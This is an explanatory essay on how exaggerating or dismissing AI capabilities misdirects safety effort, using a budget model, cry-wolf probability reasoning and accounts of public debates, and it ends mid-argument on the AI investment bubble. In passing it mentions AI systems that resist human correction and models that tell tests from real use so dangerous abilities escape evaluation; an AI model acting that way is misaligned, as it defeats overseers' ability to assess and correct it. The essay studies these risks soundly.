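# How exaggerating and dismissing AI capabilities each distort safety priorities

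## What overclaiming, underclaiming and safety priorities are

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from benefits software wrongly accusing people of fraud to a future system that its makers cannot control. Governments, companies and charities don't have enough money, expertise or political patience to work on all of them at once, so they have to choose, and their choices depend heavily on what they believe AI can do. People sometimes credit AI with abilities it lacks or dismiss abilities it has. Either mistake can misdirect effort, and those who study AI disagree about which one does so more.

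Capability means what an AI system can do when a competent person uses it, regardless of what people choose to use it for or how much it changes the world. Overclaiming is stating or implying that AI can or soon will do more than the evidence supports. Underclaiming is stating or implying that it can or soon will do less than the evidence supports.

### More or less than what?

Neither word means much without a yardstick, and a usable yardstick names a task, a date and a way of testing.

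Suppose a company announces that its program reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. One tester checks only for pneumonia, using 1,000 stored images from the hospital that supplied the program's training data. The program gets 94% right and a panel of radiologists gets 93%. Another tester, at a different hospital with older machines, checks for everything a radiologist would normally report, including fractures, tumors and misplaced tubes. There the program catches 70% of the findings and the radiologists catch 90%. The company's claim is accurate by the first test but a large overclaim by the second.

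A year later the company releases a new version that catches 91% of the findings at the second hospital. A doctor who still tells reporters that software can't match a radiologist at this work is underclaiming, although she was right the year before. Bad testing can also lower a result. If someone gives the program badly exported images, the low score mostly reflects the tester's mistake.

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated at "human parity" with professionals. Other researchers then showed that the experiment behind the announcement was badly set up. Sharoff (2026) recounts the episode in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* and adds that the parity claim looks much more reasonable in 2025.

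The definitions above depend on the evidence for a claim rather than on whether the claim is true. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a demanding standard for that evidence. A claim about AI needs either a mathematical derivation or well-designed, reproducible research whose result holds outside the original experiment, and its wording has to match what the researchers measured. A high score on a multiple-choice benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) does not justify the claim that a system understands language. By this standard, a company that guesses has overclaimed even if its guess is right. That may seem harsh, but it allows people to judge a claim when it is made, without waiting years to find out whether it was true.

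Thais applies the standard only to boasts, but it should also apply to denials, since "AI cannot do this" is also a claim about capability. People have made both errors about self-driving cars. Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that it could be achieved right away. Both were years early. In 2024, Thais criticized this sort of claim and wrote that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were not imminent. Two years later, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells driverless rides in several American cities.

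### Four questions that get mixed up

People arguing about AI often confuse what systems do now, what they will do by some date, how widely people use them, and how dangerous they are. Knowing one of these tells us little about the others. For example, a poor program for reading X-rays used in 300 hospitals may hurt far more patients than an excellent one used in three.

Even the question of what AI can do now has no single answer. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert synthesis of research written to inform governments, found that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. An enthusiast and a skeptic can therefore each pick a true example and form opposite impressions of AI.

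People can also use AI for tasks beyond its ability. Thais doubts that language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce more of it) have shown they can do human writers' work, but thinks it entirely possible that they will replace those writers anyway because of who holds the money. In a case like that, anyone who judges capability by layoffs or sales figures will overestimate it.

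In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts statements about AI by valence (roughly, whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory. She applies this framework to four familiar stances, which she names Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. In her analysis, all four exaggerate something about where AI is or where it is going. This includes Normalcy, so a calm tone doesn't prove that a claim is accurate.

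An alarmed tone doesn't prove exaggeration either. Sharoff groups technology enthusiasts and "existential technology doomers" together as overclaimers, since both describe AI as immensely powerful. Some of them surely do overclaim. But a warning makes at least two claims, one about what a system can do and one about the harm that would follow, and the first may be accurate. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a government summary of the same expert report, gives help with cyberattacks as an example of malicious use already doing harm, so warning about that is not overclaiming. Debunkers can be accurate too, as the critics of the 2018 translation experiment were. And plenty of alarm about AI comes from people who think the software is bad at its job.

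### Hype and criti-hype

Hype is overclaiming that spreads through marketing, the press and repetition. An exaggerated brochure isn't hype if nobody passes it on. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how chatbots became a sensation, Bareis (2026) stresses that the people who start a hype need an audience, and that the journalists and users who circulate the promise are more collaborators than spectators.

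Critics can also contribute to overclaiming. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that takes a technology's exaggerated powers for granted and warns about them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Vinsel's example is disinformation research that accepted technology companies' claims that their algorithms could steer what people buy and how they vote. The best-known product of that kind, from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, scored people's personalities barely better than chance.

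*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives an example of why this might matter for policy. Some companies sell software that they claim can read emotions from faces, though the scientific basis for it is very weak. A US senator publicly worried that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. If lawmakers responded by banning it at protests, employers could still use it to screen job applicants and police could still use it in other investigations, where the problem is that it doesn't work. The senator's warning could also help companies sell the software by implying that it does work. Sharma is reasoning about what could happen and doesn't measure any effect, but each step is plausible.

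Sharma and several other critics borrow the terms "wishful worries," for problems that would arise only if the technology worked as advertised, and "actual agonies," for what people suffer from it today. Vinsel has since extended the complaint to what scholars choose to study. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 piece in which he objects that academics who decry the harms of technology often research the latest hyped invention, which few people yet use.

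People can easily apply the word "criti-hype" to any warning they dislike. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies it to an open letter about the dangers of AI and to the newspapers that repeated the letter's dramatic claims. Whether the word fits depends on whether the warning exaggerates what AI can do, so anyone who uses it is also making a claim about AI capabilities, which can become outdated. In 2022, Raji and colleagues described the fear of losing control of a very intelligent system as "extremely premature". By 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* included possible loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI.

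*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay by critics of the industry, raises a more basic objection to this whole vocabulary, arguing that calling things hype mixes up technical questions with social, political and economic ones. The critics have a point. Proving that a tool falls short of its advertising doesn't show who owns it or whom it will put out of work, and a tool that does exactly what its makers promised can still leave people worse off.

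### Mistakes, lies and indifference

Some people misstate what AI can do by mistake. Some researchers, for example, test a system on data too similar to its training data and report the misleadingly good result in good faith. Other people exaggerate by cheating. Thais recounts that the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of ImageNet, a popular image-recognition benchmark, and used the inflated result in its marketing.

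Much of what circulates falls between the two. Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the facts to hide them. Bareis thinks most of the people who drive AI hype are bullshitting rather than lying, because they want attention, followers and investment and don't care whether their promises are true.

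Words with both an everyday and a technical meaning make overclaiming easier. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives examples such as "reasoning". To most people the word means thinking a problem through, but in the technical literature it can mean only that a model writes out intermediate text before its answer. A company can advertise a model using the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when somebody objects. The paper calls such use strategic even when no individual means to deceive, because the misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

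Underclaims can also be strategic. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the temptation for researchers to play up a system's limits in the hope of discouraging a harmful use. Motive is hard to establish from outside, and it may not matter much for where safety effort goes, since an honest mistake misleads a regulator just as much as a deliberate distortion. Motive matters more when deciding how to respond, because better evidence can correct a sincere error but will do little to sway someone who never cared about the evidence.

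### Harm from failure and harm from ability

Harm from failure happens when people trust a system with something it does badly. Raji and colleagues open with MIDAS, an algorithm in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. One accused person had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Harm from ability is possible only because a system works well. Examples include skilled misuse and loss of human control over a system capable enough to resist correction.

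Facial recognition can cause harm both by failing and by working. It can lead police to arrest the wrong man, and it can help a police state identify a dissident. Better accuracy would prevent the first harm but make the second more likely. The remedies differ too. Raji and colleagues argue that there is no need to weigh costs against benefits for a product that doesn't work, because it doesn't deserve its place on the market. That weighing is still necessary for a system whose usefulness and danger come from the same ability.

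Official lists don't always divide risks this way. According to IISD, the *International AI Safety Report* has three categories, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control. Loss of control counts here as harm from ability because a system must be capable to escape control, though it is also a malfunction in the sense that the system isn't working as its makers intended.

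### Safety priorities and their distortion

Safety priorities are how much attention, money and regulatory urgency (how soon and how firmly governments act) a society gives to the risks of AI in total, and how it divides each of these among those risks. One can increase without the others. For example, a risk can fill the newspapers for a year without anyone funding work on it or writing a law.

Distortion is the gap between how effort is actually spent and how it would be spent if beliefs about capability were accurate. Suppose a government with an accurate view of AI's abilities would spend $50 million on checking products already in use and $50 million on preparing for skilled misuse. If it instead spends $80 million on the first and $20 million on the second, it has misdirected $30 million. Dividing the money evenly but spending only $40 million in total would also be a distortion.

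Nobody can observe the undistorted division directly, which makes the idea hard to apply. Two officials with the same accurate beliefs might still divide the money differently, because one cares more about people suffering now and the other about a disaster that may never come. So the comparison only works if values are held fixed. Lobbying and elections also affect budgets, so an odd-looking budget is weak evidence that anybody was wrong about AI.

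A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, and the cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because of earlier false alarms. Complacency is preparing too little for a risk because people believe it is small or distant. The distraction claim is that talk of extreme future risk draws concern or resources away from present harms.

The evidence for these distortions is uneven. A formal model can show how a wrong belief would misdirect a budget, but not how often this happens. Studies of research papers, company statements and news stories document misstatements. Scored forecasts show whether people overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress. The people scored include superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world events. Surveys record what experts and the public believe, and experiments test how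 people respond to warnings. Earlier technologies provide cases with known outcomes, and deployed AI systems provide evidence of actual harms. The record of attention, spending and regulation from 2023 to 2026 bears most directly on safety priorities, but so much else changed in those years that causes are hard to separate.

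## How wrong beliefs about capability misdirect safety effort: a model

Suppose a government has a yearly budget of 100 units to split between two hazards, harm from failure and harm from ability. Without any spending, each would do 100 units of damage a year. Spending x on a hazard reduces its damage to 100 × exp(−x/50). The first 50 units cut the damage from 100 to about 37 and the next 50 cut it to about 14, so the first units spent on a hazard reduce damage the most. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything about real AI. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, used the same kind of curve to describe how preparation reduces flood damage.

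A government with accurate beliefs spends 50 on each hazard. Each hazard then does 36.8 units of damage, 73.6 in total, and no other split gives a lower total.

Now suppose officials believe exaggerated claims about AI. They think the systems are very powerful, so they double their estimate of harm from ability to 200. They also think the systems work well, so they halve their estimate of harm from failure to 50. They will move money toward ability until the last unit seems to do equal good on both sides:

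200 × exp(−a/50) = 50 × exp(−f/50)

Here a is spending on ability and f is spending on failure. Taking logarithms gives a − f = 50 × ln 4, or about 69. Since a and f add up to 100, about 85 goes to ability and 15 to failure. The real hazards haven't changed, so harm from ability falls to 18.4 while harm from failure rises to 73.6, which equals the total harm from both under accurate beliefs. The total is now 92, a quarter more.

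Underclaiming by the same factors reverses the split. Officials who think AI is weak and unreliable spend 85 on failure and 15 on ability, and the total damage is again 92.

With these numbers, the damage depends heavily on the size of the error. If officials set one estimate 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the damage rises by only about 2%, so slight exaggeration does almost no harm. If they triple one estimate and divide the other by three, all the money goes to one hazard and the damage reaches 113.5.

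### When the total changes

People may spend more in total on reducing AI's dangers the more powerful they think AI is. Suppose overclaiming raises the budget to 140 and underclaiming cuts it to 60.

| Beliefs | Budget | Spent on failure | Spent on ability | Damage from failure | Damage from ability | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 50 | 50 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 73.6 |
| Overclaiming | 100 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 73.6 | 18.4 | 92.0 |
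| Underclaiming | 100 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 73.6 | 92.0 |
| Overclaiming | 140 | 35.3 | 104.7 | 49.3 | 12.3 | 61.6 |
| Underclaiming | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30.1 | 100 | 130.1 |

Overclaiming now seems to do better than accuracy, with damage of 61.6 compared with 73.6, but only because the overclaiming government spent 140 instead of 100. With accurate beliefs, spending 140 would have reduced the damage to 49.3. People hurt by faulty products are still worse off under overclaiming than under the accurate budget of 100. The underclaiming government spends nothing on ability, because it expects even the first unit spent there to do less good than the last unit spent on failure.

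Which error is worse depends on how heavily damage is weighed against money. Underclaiming does 68.5 more units of damage than overclaiming but spends 80 fewer units of money. If a unit of damage is as bad as a unit of spending, underclaiming is slightly better overall, with a combined total of 190 compared with 202 for overclaiming. Overclaiming becomes the better of the two once a unit of damage counts for more than about 1.17 units of money. Most people would probably give damage at least that much weight when it means deaths, but that is a judgment about values.

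The totals of 140 and 60 are assumptions too. With either error, the officials expect 250 units of damage if they do nothing, so the arithmetic gives no reason for one to raise the budget and the other to cut it. In reality, the total could move the other way, because a minister who thinks AI is marvelous may decide to leave AI companies alone.

The two errors can also do unequal damage if one takes longer to correct. The 85/15 split does 18.4 units of extra damage each year it lasts. Suppose a government can undo the effects of overclaiming within a year by pulling faulty software, but needs four years to build the safeguards against skilled misuse that it neglected while underclaiming. The same size of mistake then does 18.4 units of extra damage when the government overclaims and 73.6 when it underclaims. Real correction times may not fit these figures. In the Michigan fraud case, clearing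 one man took two years.

Some damage is also permanent, which a sum of yearly losses doesn't show. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after release. It describes loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it. A government that underestimates such a hazard may not get a second year to correct the split. But precautions can also be hard to reverse, and the report warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

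### One budget or several

The calculation assumes that spending on both hazards comes from one budget, which has to be checked against the spending record of 2023 to 2026. Separate budgets would stop overspending on one hazard from directly taking money from the other, but they wouldn't remove the distortion. An official who believes that a fraud detector works has little reason to check it, however much money she has. The distraction claim therefore describes only one way overclaiming could lead people to neglect harm from failure.

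Some spending also helps with both hazards. An incident-reporting system, for example, can record both wrongful arrests and cyberattacks. The more money goes to such work, the less a wrong split between the hazards matters.

### When to act on a warning

Officials get many of their beliefs about AI from other people's warnings, and they can't act on every warning. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability that the loss will happen without it. The average loss without the precaution is p × L, while the precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. Officials therefore do better on average by taking the precaution when p × L is greater than C, which means when p > C/L.

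*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this model to Aesop's fable. Answering a call costs the villagers $60, because six of them each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the boy calls every time the chance is just over 10%, about nine in ten of his calls will be false alarms, and the villagers should still answer all of them. In the fable, they lose patience at a false alarm rate of around 67%.

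*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay that applies this reasoning to AI, argues that if a disaster is 100 times as bad as the precaution, preventing it is worth up to 99 false alarms. It suggests that people who see real dangers may keep quiet because they expect a single false alarm to discredit them. A commenter on the essay points out that the shepherd may think a wolf is 100 times as bad as a false alarm while his neighbors think it is only ten times as bad. If both put the chance of a wolf at 3%, he is right to call and they are right to stay home. A researcher who fears human extinction and a minister who fears losing an industry could reach the same impasse even if they agree on all the facts.

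The rule is easy to abuse because anyone who names a large enough loss can push C/L close to zero and justify almost any precaution. One safeguard is to count in L only the loss the precaution would prevent. If a law has a one in ten chance of stopping the disaster, L is a tenth of the total loss, and the probability needed to justify the law is ten times as high.

### How a source loses its audience

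The villagers weren't necessarily foolish, since they also learned something about the boy from each false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much.

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 70% chance that a source is reliable. A reliable source's warnings prove false 30% of the time and an unreliable source's 90% of the time. The chance that the first warning is true is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%. After one false alarm, the chance that the source is reliable becomes

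(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 44%.

A second false alarm lowers it to 21% and a third to about 8%. The chance that the next warning is true falls from 52% to 36%, then 22%, then about 15%. If acting takes a fifth of the resources it would save, the audience acts only when that chance is above 20%, so it responds to the first three warnings and ignores the fourth.

Ignoring the fourth warning is the right choice given what the audience knows, but about 15% of the time it leads to disaster. After such a disaster, the audience's trust recovers to 38%, and the audience would act on a fifth warning.

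Sawada and colleagues built a similar effect into a flood simulation in which preparedness depends on people's memory of past floods and their trust in forecasters. In one run, repeated false alarms over about ten years reduced that trust. When a severe flood came 12 years later, it did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, even though the forecasters had correctly warned of it. False alarms therefore did harm even when precautions were free. Trust mattered most where strong defenses made floods rare, because people had few floods to remember. A kind of AI disaster that has never happened would be an extreme case, because people would have none to remember. Missed floods also reduced trust, so forecasters couldn't protect their reputation simply by not issuing warnings.

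Roulston and Smith examined whether forecasters should save their warnings for when they are nearly sure, using a model in which compliance falls as false alarms increase. In a simple version with cheap precautions, forecasters did best by waiting to warn until the chance of bad weather reached about 58%, far above C/L. But when the event was rare and listeners were very intolerant of false alarms, waiting reduced the average cost by less than 5%. Such listeners respond only to near-certain forecasts, and forecasters can hardly ever be near certain of a rare event. AI catastrophes look more like this second case, which suggests that staying silent about them would gain little.

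*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that orders people out of a building, and favors restoring the authority's credibility through better threat detection. Making the order more burdensome for the authority to give also restores credibility, but wastefully. Real audiences may be more forgiving than the audiences in any of these models. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as before.

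### What counts as a false alarm

The Bayesian audience lost faith so quickly because it expected a reliable source to be right 70% of the time. Someone who honestly warns of unlikely disasters will be right far less often. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers treat each "5% chance" as a claim that a wolf is there, and they stop coming just before one arrives. Even if the boy's estimates are perfect, there is an 86% chance that his first three warnings will all be false alarms.

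Three false alarms should reduce trust in such a source much less. Suppose a good source's warnings come true 10% of the time and a bad source's 2% of the time. After three false alarms, trust falls only from 70% to 64%, and the chance that the next warning is true falls from 7.6% to 7.2%. An audience that acts on any probability above 5% should still act on the next warning, while one that acts only above 20% should not have acted on any of them. Whether three false alarms should ruin a source's reputation therefore depends on the probability it gave, and the audience can't judge this when the source gave none or a newspaper left it out. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which giving people probabilities improved their decisions, though not as much as it could have.

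If someone said two years ago that a disaster would probably happen within ten years, it is too early to call the warning false. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the mathematics for a similar case, in which a person searches a desk for a letter that may not be in it. Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer.

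The same formula applies when years pass without a disaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a disaster within ten years, equally likely to happen in any of them. After two quiet years, the chance of a disaster in the remaining eight is 44%, and the chance of one in the coming year has risen from 5% to 5.6%. Quiet years are also weak evidence about whether the forecaster is right. If the audience thinks there is a 70% chance that the forecaster is right and a 30% chance that the true ten-year risk is only 5%, two quiet years should lower its confidence in the forecaster from 70% to 68%.

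A warning with no date has the opposite problem, because it can never be shown to be false. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about predictions that AI will kill everyone. Bayes' rule partly supports the complaint. If no outcome could count against a warning, the passage of time can't count in its favor either, so its source should gain no credibility as time passes. But a vague warning can still rest on good evidence, which people can examine without waiting for the outcome.

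A warning can also look false because it led to precautions that worked, so nothing happened. And in the AI debate, the warnings come from many people who disagree. Some put the chance of disaster near zero and others near certainty, so an audience that treats them as one source will blame careful forecasters for mistakes that careless ones made.

Finally, the danger may be growing. The Bayesian audience treated every warning as if it were about the same danger, but a false alarm about a weak AI system is little evidence about a much stronger one. Suppose a new system triples the odds that the source's next warning is true. After three false alarms those odds were about 15 to 85. Tripling them raises the probability to about 34%, so the audience should start listening again. Growth would also change the best budget. If the true harm from ability doubled while harm from failure stayed the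 same, the best split of 100 units would be about 67 to 33. A government whose safeguards take years to build would have to start building them before the doubling.

### How much evidence is enough

The rule for acting on warnings resembles an argument in philosophy. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A company should want to be surer that its medicine isn't poisonous than that its belt buckles aren't defective. Philosophers call this inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* discusses both Rudner's version and Heather Douglas's from 2009, in which scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly.

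Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies this to claims that an AI system is safe. The worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence should be that it won't happen. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. By this standard, the claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon needs much stronger evidence than the claim that it can't count the objects in a photograph, though both say that AI lacks an ability. Such evidence may be scarce. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems' goals compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded the papers.

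Inductive risk doesn't always favor caution about AI. If wrongly banning a useful medical program would cause deaths, the ban needs strong evidence too. Some have long objected that scientists should just report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Roulston and Smith take this view of weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives only a yes or no has to guess how much users stand to lose and how well they tolerate false alarms, and giving a probability avoids that guesswork. The objection is harder to apply to AI, where researchers have to choose which tests to run and which results to trust before they can offer any probability.

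*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that social and political values should influence even how people define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking. This is partly right, since a definition determines which abilities people look for. But it is riskier to let values influence estimates of what a system can do. In the budget calculation, an official who inflates her estimate of one hazard to be safe takes money away from protecting people exposed to the other. She can keep her estimate accurate and still be cautious by acting at a lower probability.

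Governments often have to make decisions about AI before they have good evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the harm. According to the 2026 edition, the main causes are that researchers can't yet reliably predict or explain what AI systems do and that companies keep much of what they know to themselves. The 2026 edition adds that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

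Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before adopting AI policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch, so a record without accidents can be weak evidence of safety. They also quote the other side. One group of researchers wants a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there is no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. If they are right, nobody can estimate p, and the rule p > C/L gives no answer.

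The disagreement here is smaller than it appears. Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to start with measures that produce evidence. These tend to be cheap, so a small probability of harm is enough to justify them, whereas an expensive and lasting restriction requires a larger one.

The audience that thought the fourth warning 15% likely to be true does nothing, because acting would cost 20 and the expected loss from not acting is 15% of 100, or 15. If it could pay 2 for a test that reveals whether the danger is real, it would pay for the precaution only in the 15% of cases where the test finds a danger, which costs 3 on average. Including the test, its average cost would fall from 15 to 5.

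Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms but defers work on some risks until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. It predicts that people will foresee those risks in time, provided safety research speeds up too. The test in the example likewise helps only if it gives the right answer and leaves enough time to build the safeguard. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

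## The arguments about which error does more damage

The budget model can't show which error is worse in practice, because that depends on how large each error is and how long it lasts. Most people who argue about it are still confident in their answer. One side thinks exaggeration leads governments to work on imaginary problems, and the other thinks dismissal leaves them unprepared for real ones.

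### Limited attention

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an early case against overclaiming in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He argues that governments have limited attention, money and political capital, so focusing on superintelligence (AI that would surpass people at virtually everything) leaves less for privacy, bias and unreliable products. Because he considers superintelligence speculative and the other problems certain, he thinks this is a poor use of those resources.

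O'Shaughnessy's main example is a set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any that existed then, so they placed few requirements on the products companies were already selling. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress a licensing scheme for future models and, in O'Shaughnessy's account, dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also warns that requiring a license before training would hurt small companies and open-source developers. Once officials treat AI as a security emergency, they make decisions in bodies like the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

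The premise that attention is fixed may be wrong, because a frightening prediction might bring new people and money to AI policy, and some of those people might work on ordinary problems. O'Shaughnessy could answer that a legislature still has a limited number of days for hearings. Researchers have tested the distraction claim on individual readers, but those tests don't show how a legislature divides its time.

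His doubts about capability have held up less well. He noted that huge investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off, and he thought the rising cost of computing power might slow progress. Driverless taxis are now a business, and companies spend far more on computing than they did in 2023. But his argument that the ordinary problems would stay urgent however AI developed doesn't depend on his forecast. The White House example is also weaker than it looks, because the companies might have agreed to nothing without the talk of superintelligence.

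The linguist Emily Bender hosts a podcast that mocks AI hype with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *"AI Safety" Is AI Hype* (2024), an issue of the podcast's newsletter, Bender argues that people who fear AI and people who promote it talk in nearly the same way, and that both keep attention on the technology and away from the people who build it, sell it or suffer from it. She criticizes a magazine article about a report for the US government that warned of an extinction-level threat. The report proposed a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, and possibly jail for people who publish the inner workings of powerful models. Bender objects that such rules would not address the harms she considers real, such as the theft of creative work and the exploitation of the workers who clean up the systems' output.

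People who use similar language don't necessarily support similar policies, though. Bender groups the report with an open letter about building AI "for a better future," whose signers included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would be unlikely to welcome a ceiling on training. But Bender points out that the suggested ceiling is just above what companies have already built. A limit there could protect them from new competitors.

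Her argument also depends on her doubt that AI is much more useful than a web search to someone planning an attack. That doubt was about the systems of 2024. By 2026, the Australian government's summary of the *International AI Safety Report* listed help with cyberattacks among the harms already happening.

Overclaiming could cause harm even if attention were unlimited. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) worries that people who hear that AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability will assume that today's AI is reliable enough for jobs it can't do. Its failures in those jobs would then cause harm. He gives no measurements, and the effect could be the opposite, since people who hear that AI is dangerous may be slower to trust it. But the worry is reasonable when a manager hears the forecast from a salesperson.

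### Who gains from the warnings

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he repeated the warning to the television host Anderson Cooper. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded almost immediately with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says each new warning brings in billions more from investors, and he considers the resulting concentration of power dangerous in itself.

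Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that warnings about AI help sell it by implying that a machine that could destroy humanity must also be worth an enormous investment. Seymour goes further than Marcus and treats the warnings as a way for insiders to advertise the importance of their own work.

The evidence is against Seymour on motive. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he wouldn't profit from a rise in the company's value. Coxon also wrote that senior people tone down their fears for the press, which would be unlikely if the warnings were marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Marcus accepts that these people mean what they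 say.

Their sincerity doesn't refute Marcus, because his argument is about the effect of the warnings, and an honest warning can still attract investors. The weak point is his claim that the warnings cause the investment, since investors may be responding to sales and better products. Testing this would require comparing how investment changes after warnings with how it changes after product launches, which Marcus doesn't attempt.

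Companies have a more obvious interest in claims about rapid progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with the work explained 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report appeared about two weeks before the company planned to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust from a company with a great deal to gain.

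Marcus also disputes the prediction itself. He says that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. He thinks superintelligence will probably come eventually, so he isn't denying AI's potential. He disagrees with Coxon partly about when it will arrive, but mostly about what would follow.

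### Spent credibility

Failed predictions may also reduce trust in later, better-founded warnings. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht warns people who work on policy for advanced AI that their reputations and proposals are at risk as soon as policymakers start to think an AI bubble has burst. He adds that a bubble can form on top of a real phenomenon, so advocates could lose their audience even if they were right about the technology.

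So far, repeated alarms don't seem to have exhausted the public's attention. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable protest over safety from inside the leading companies in that time, and it drew a bigger response than the earlier ones. But attention doesn't show trust, since people can share a warning millions of times without believing it. If the warning gives a date as near as 2030, their belief in it will soon be tested.

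The public can only ever see warnings of extinction fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. Hubinger's estimate allows a probability of up to nearly 90% that extinction doesn't happen within ten years, in which case his critics could say he had raised a false alarm. People who make such forecasts can protect themselves by also predicting smaller events that would come first, such as a particular ability appearing by a particular year.

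### The investment bubble

Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that exaggerating AI's capabilities threatens people's savings and jobs through the stock market. Scherer first observes that even the industry's political opponents have accepted its claims about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The main source for that number was ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to judge which occupations were vulnerable.

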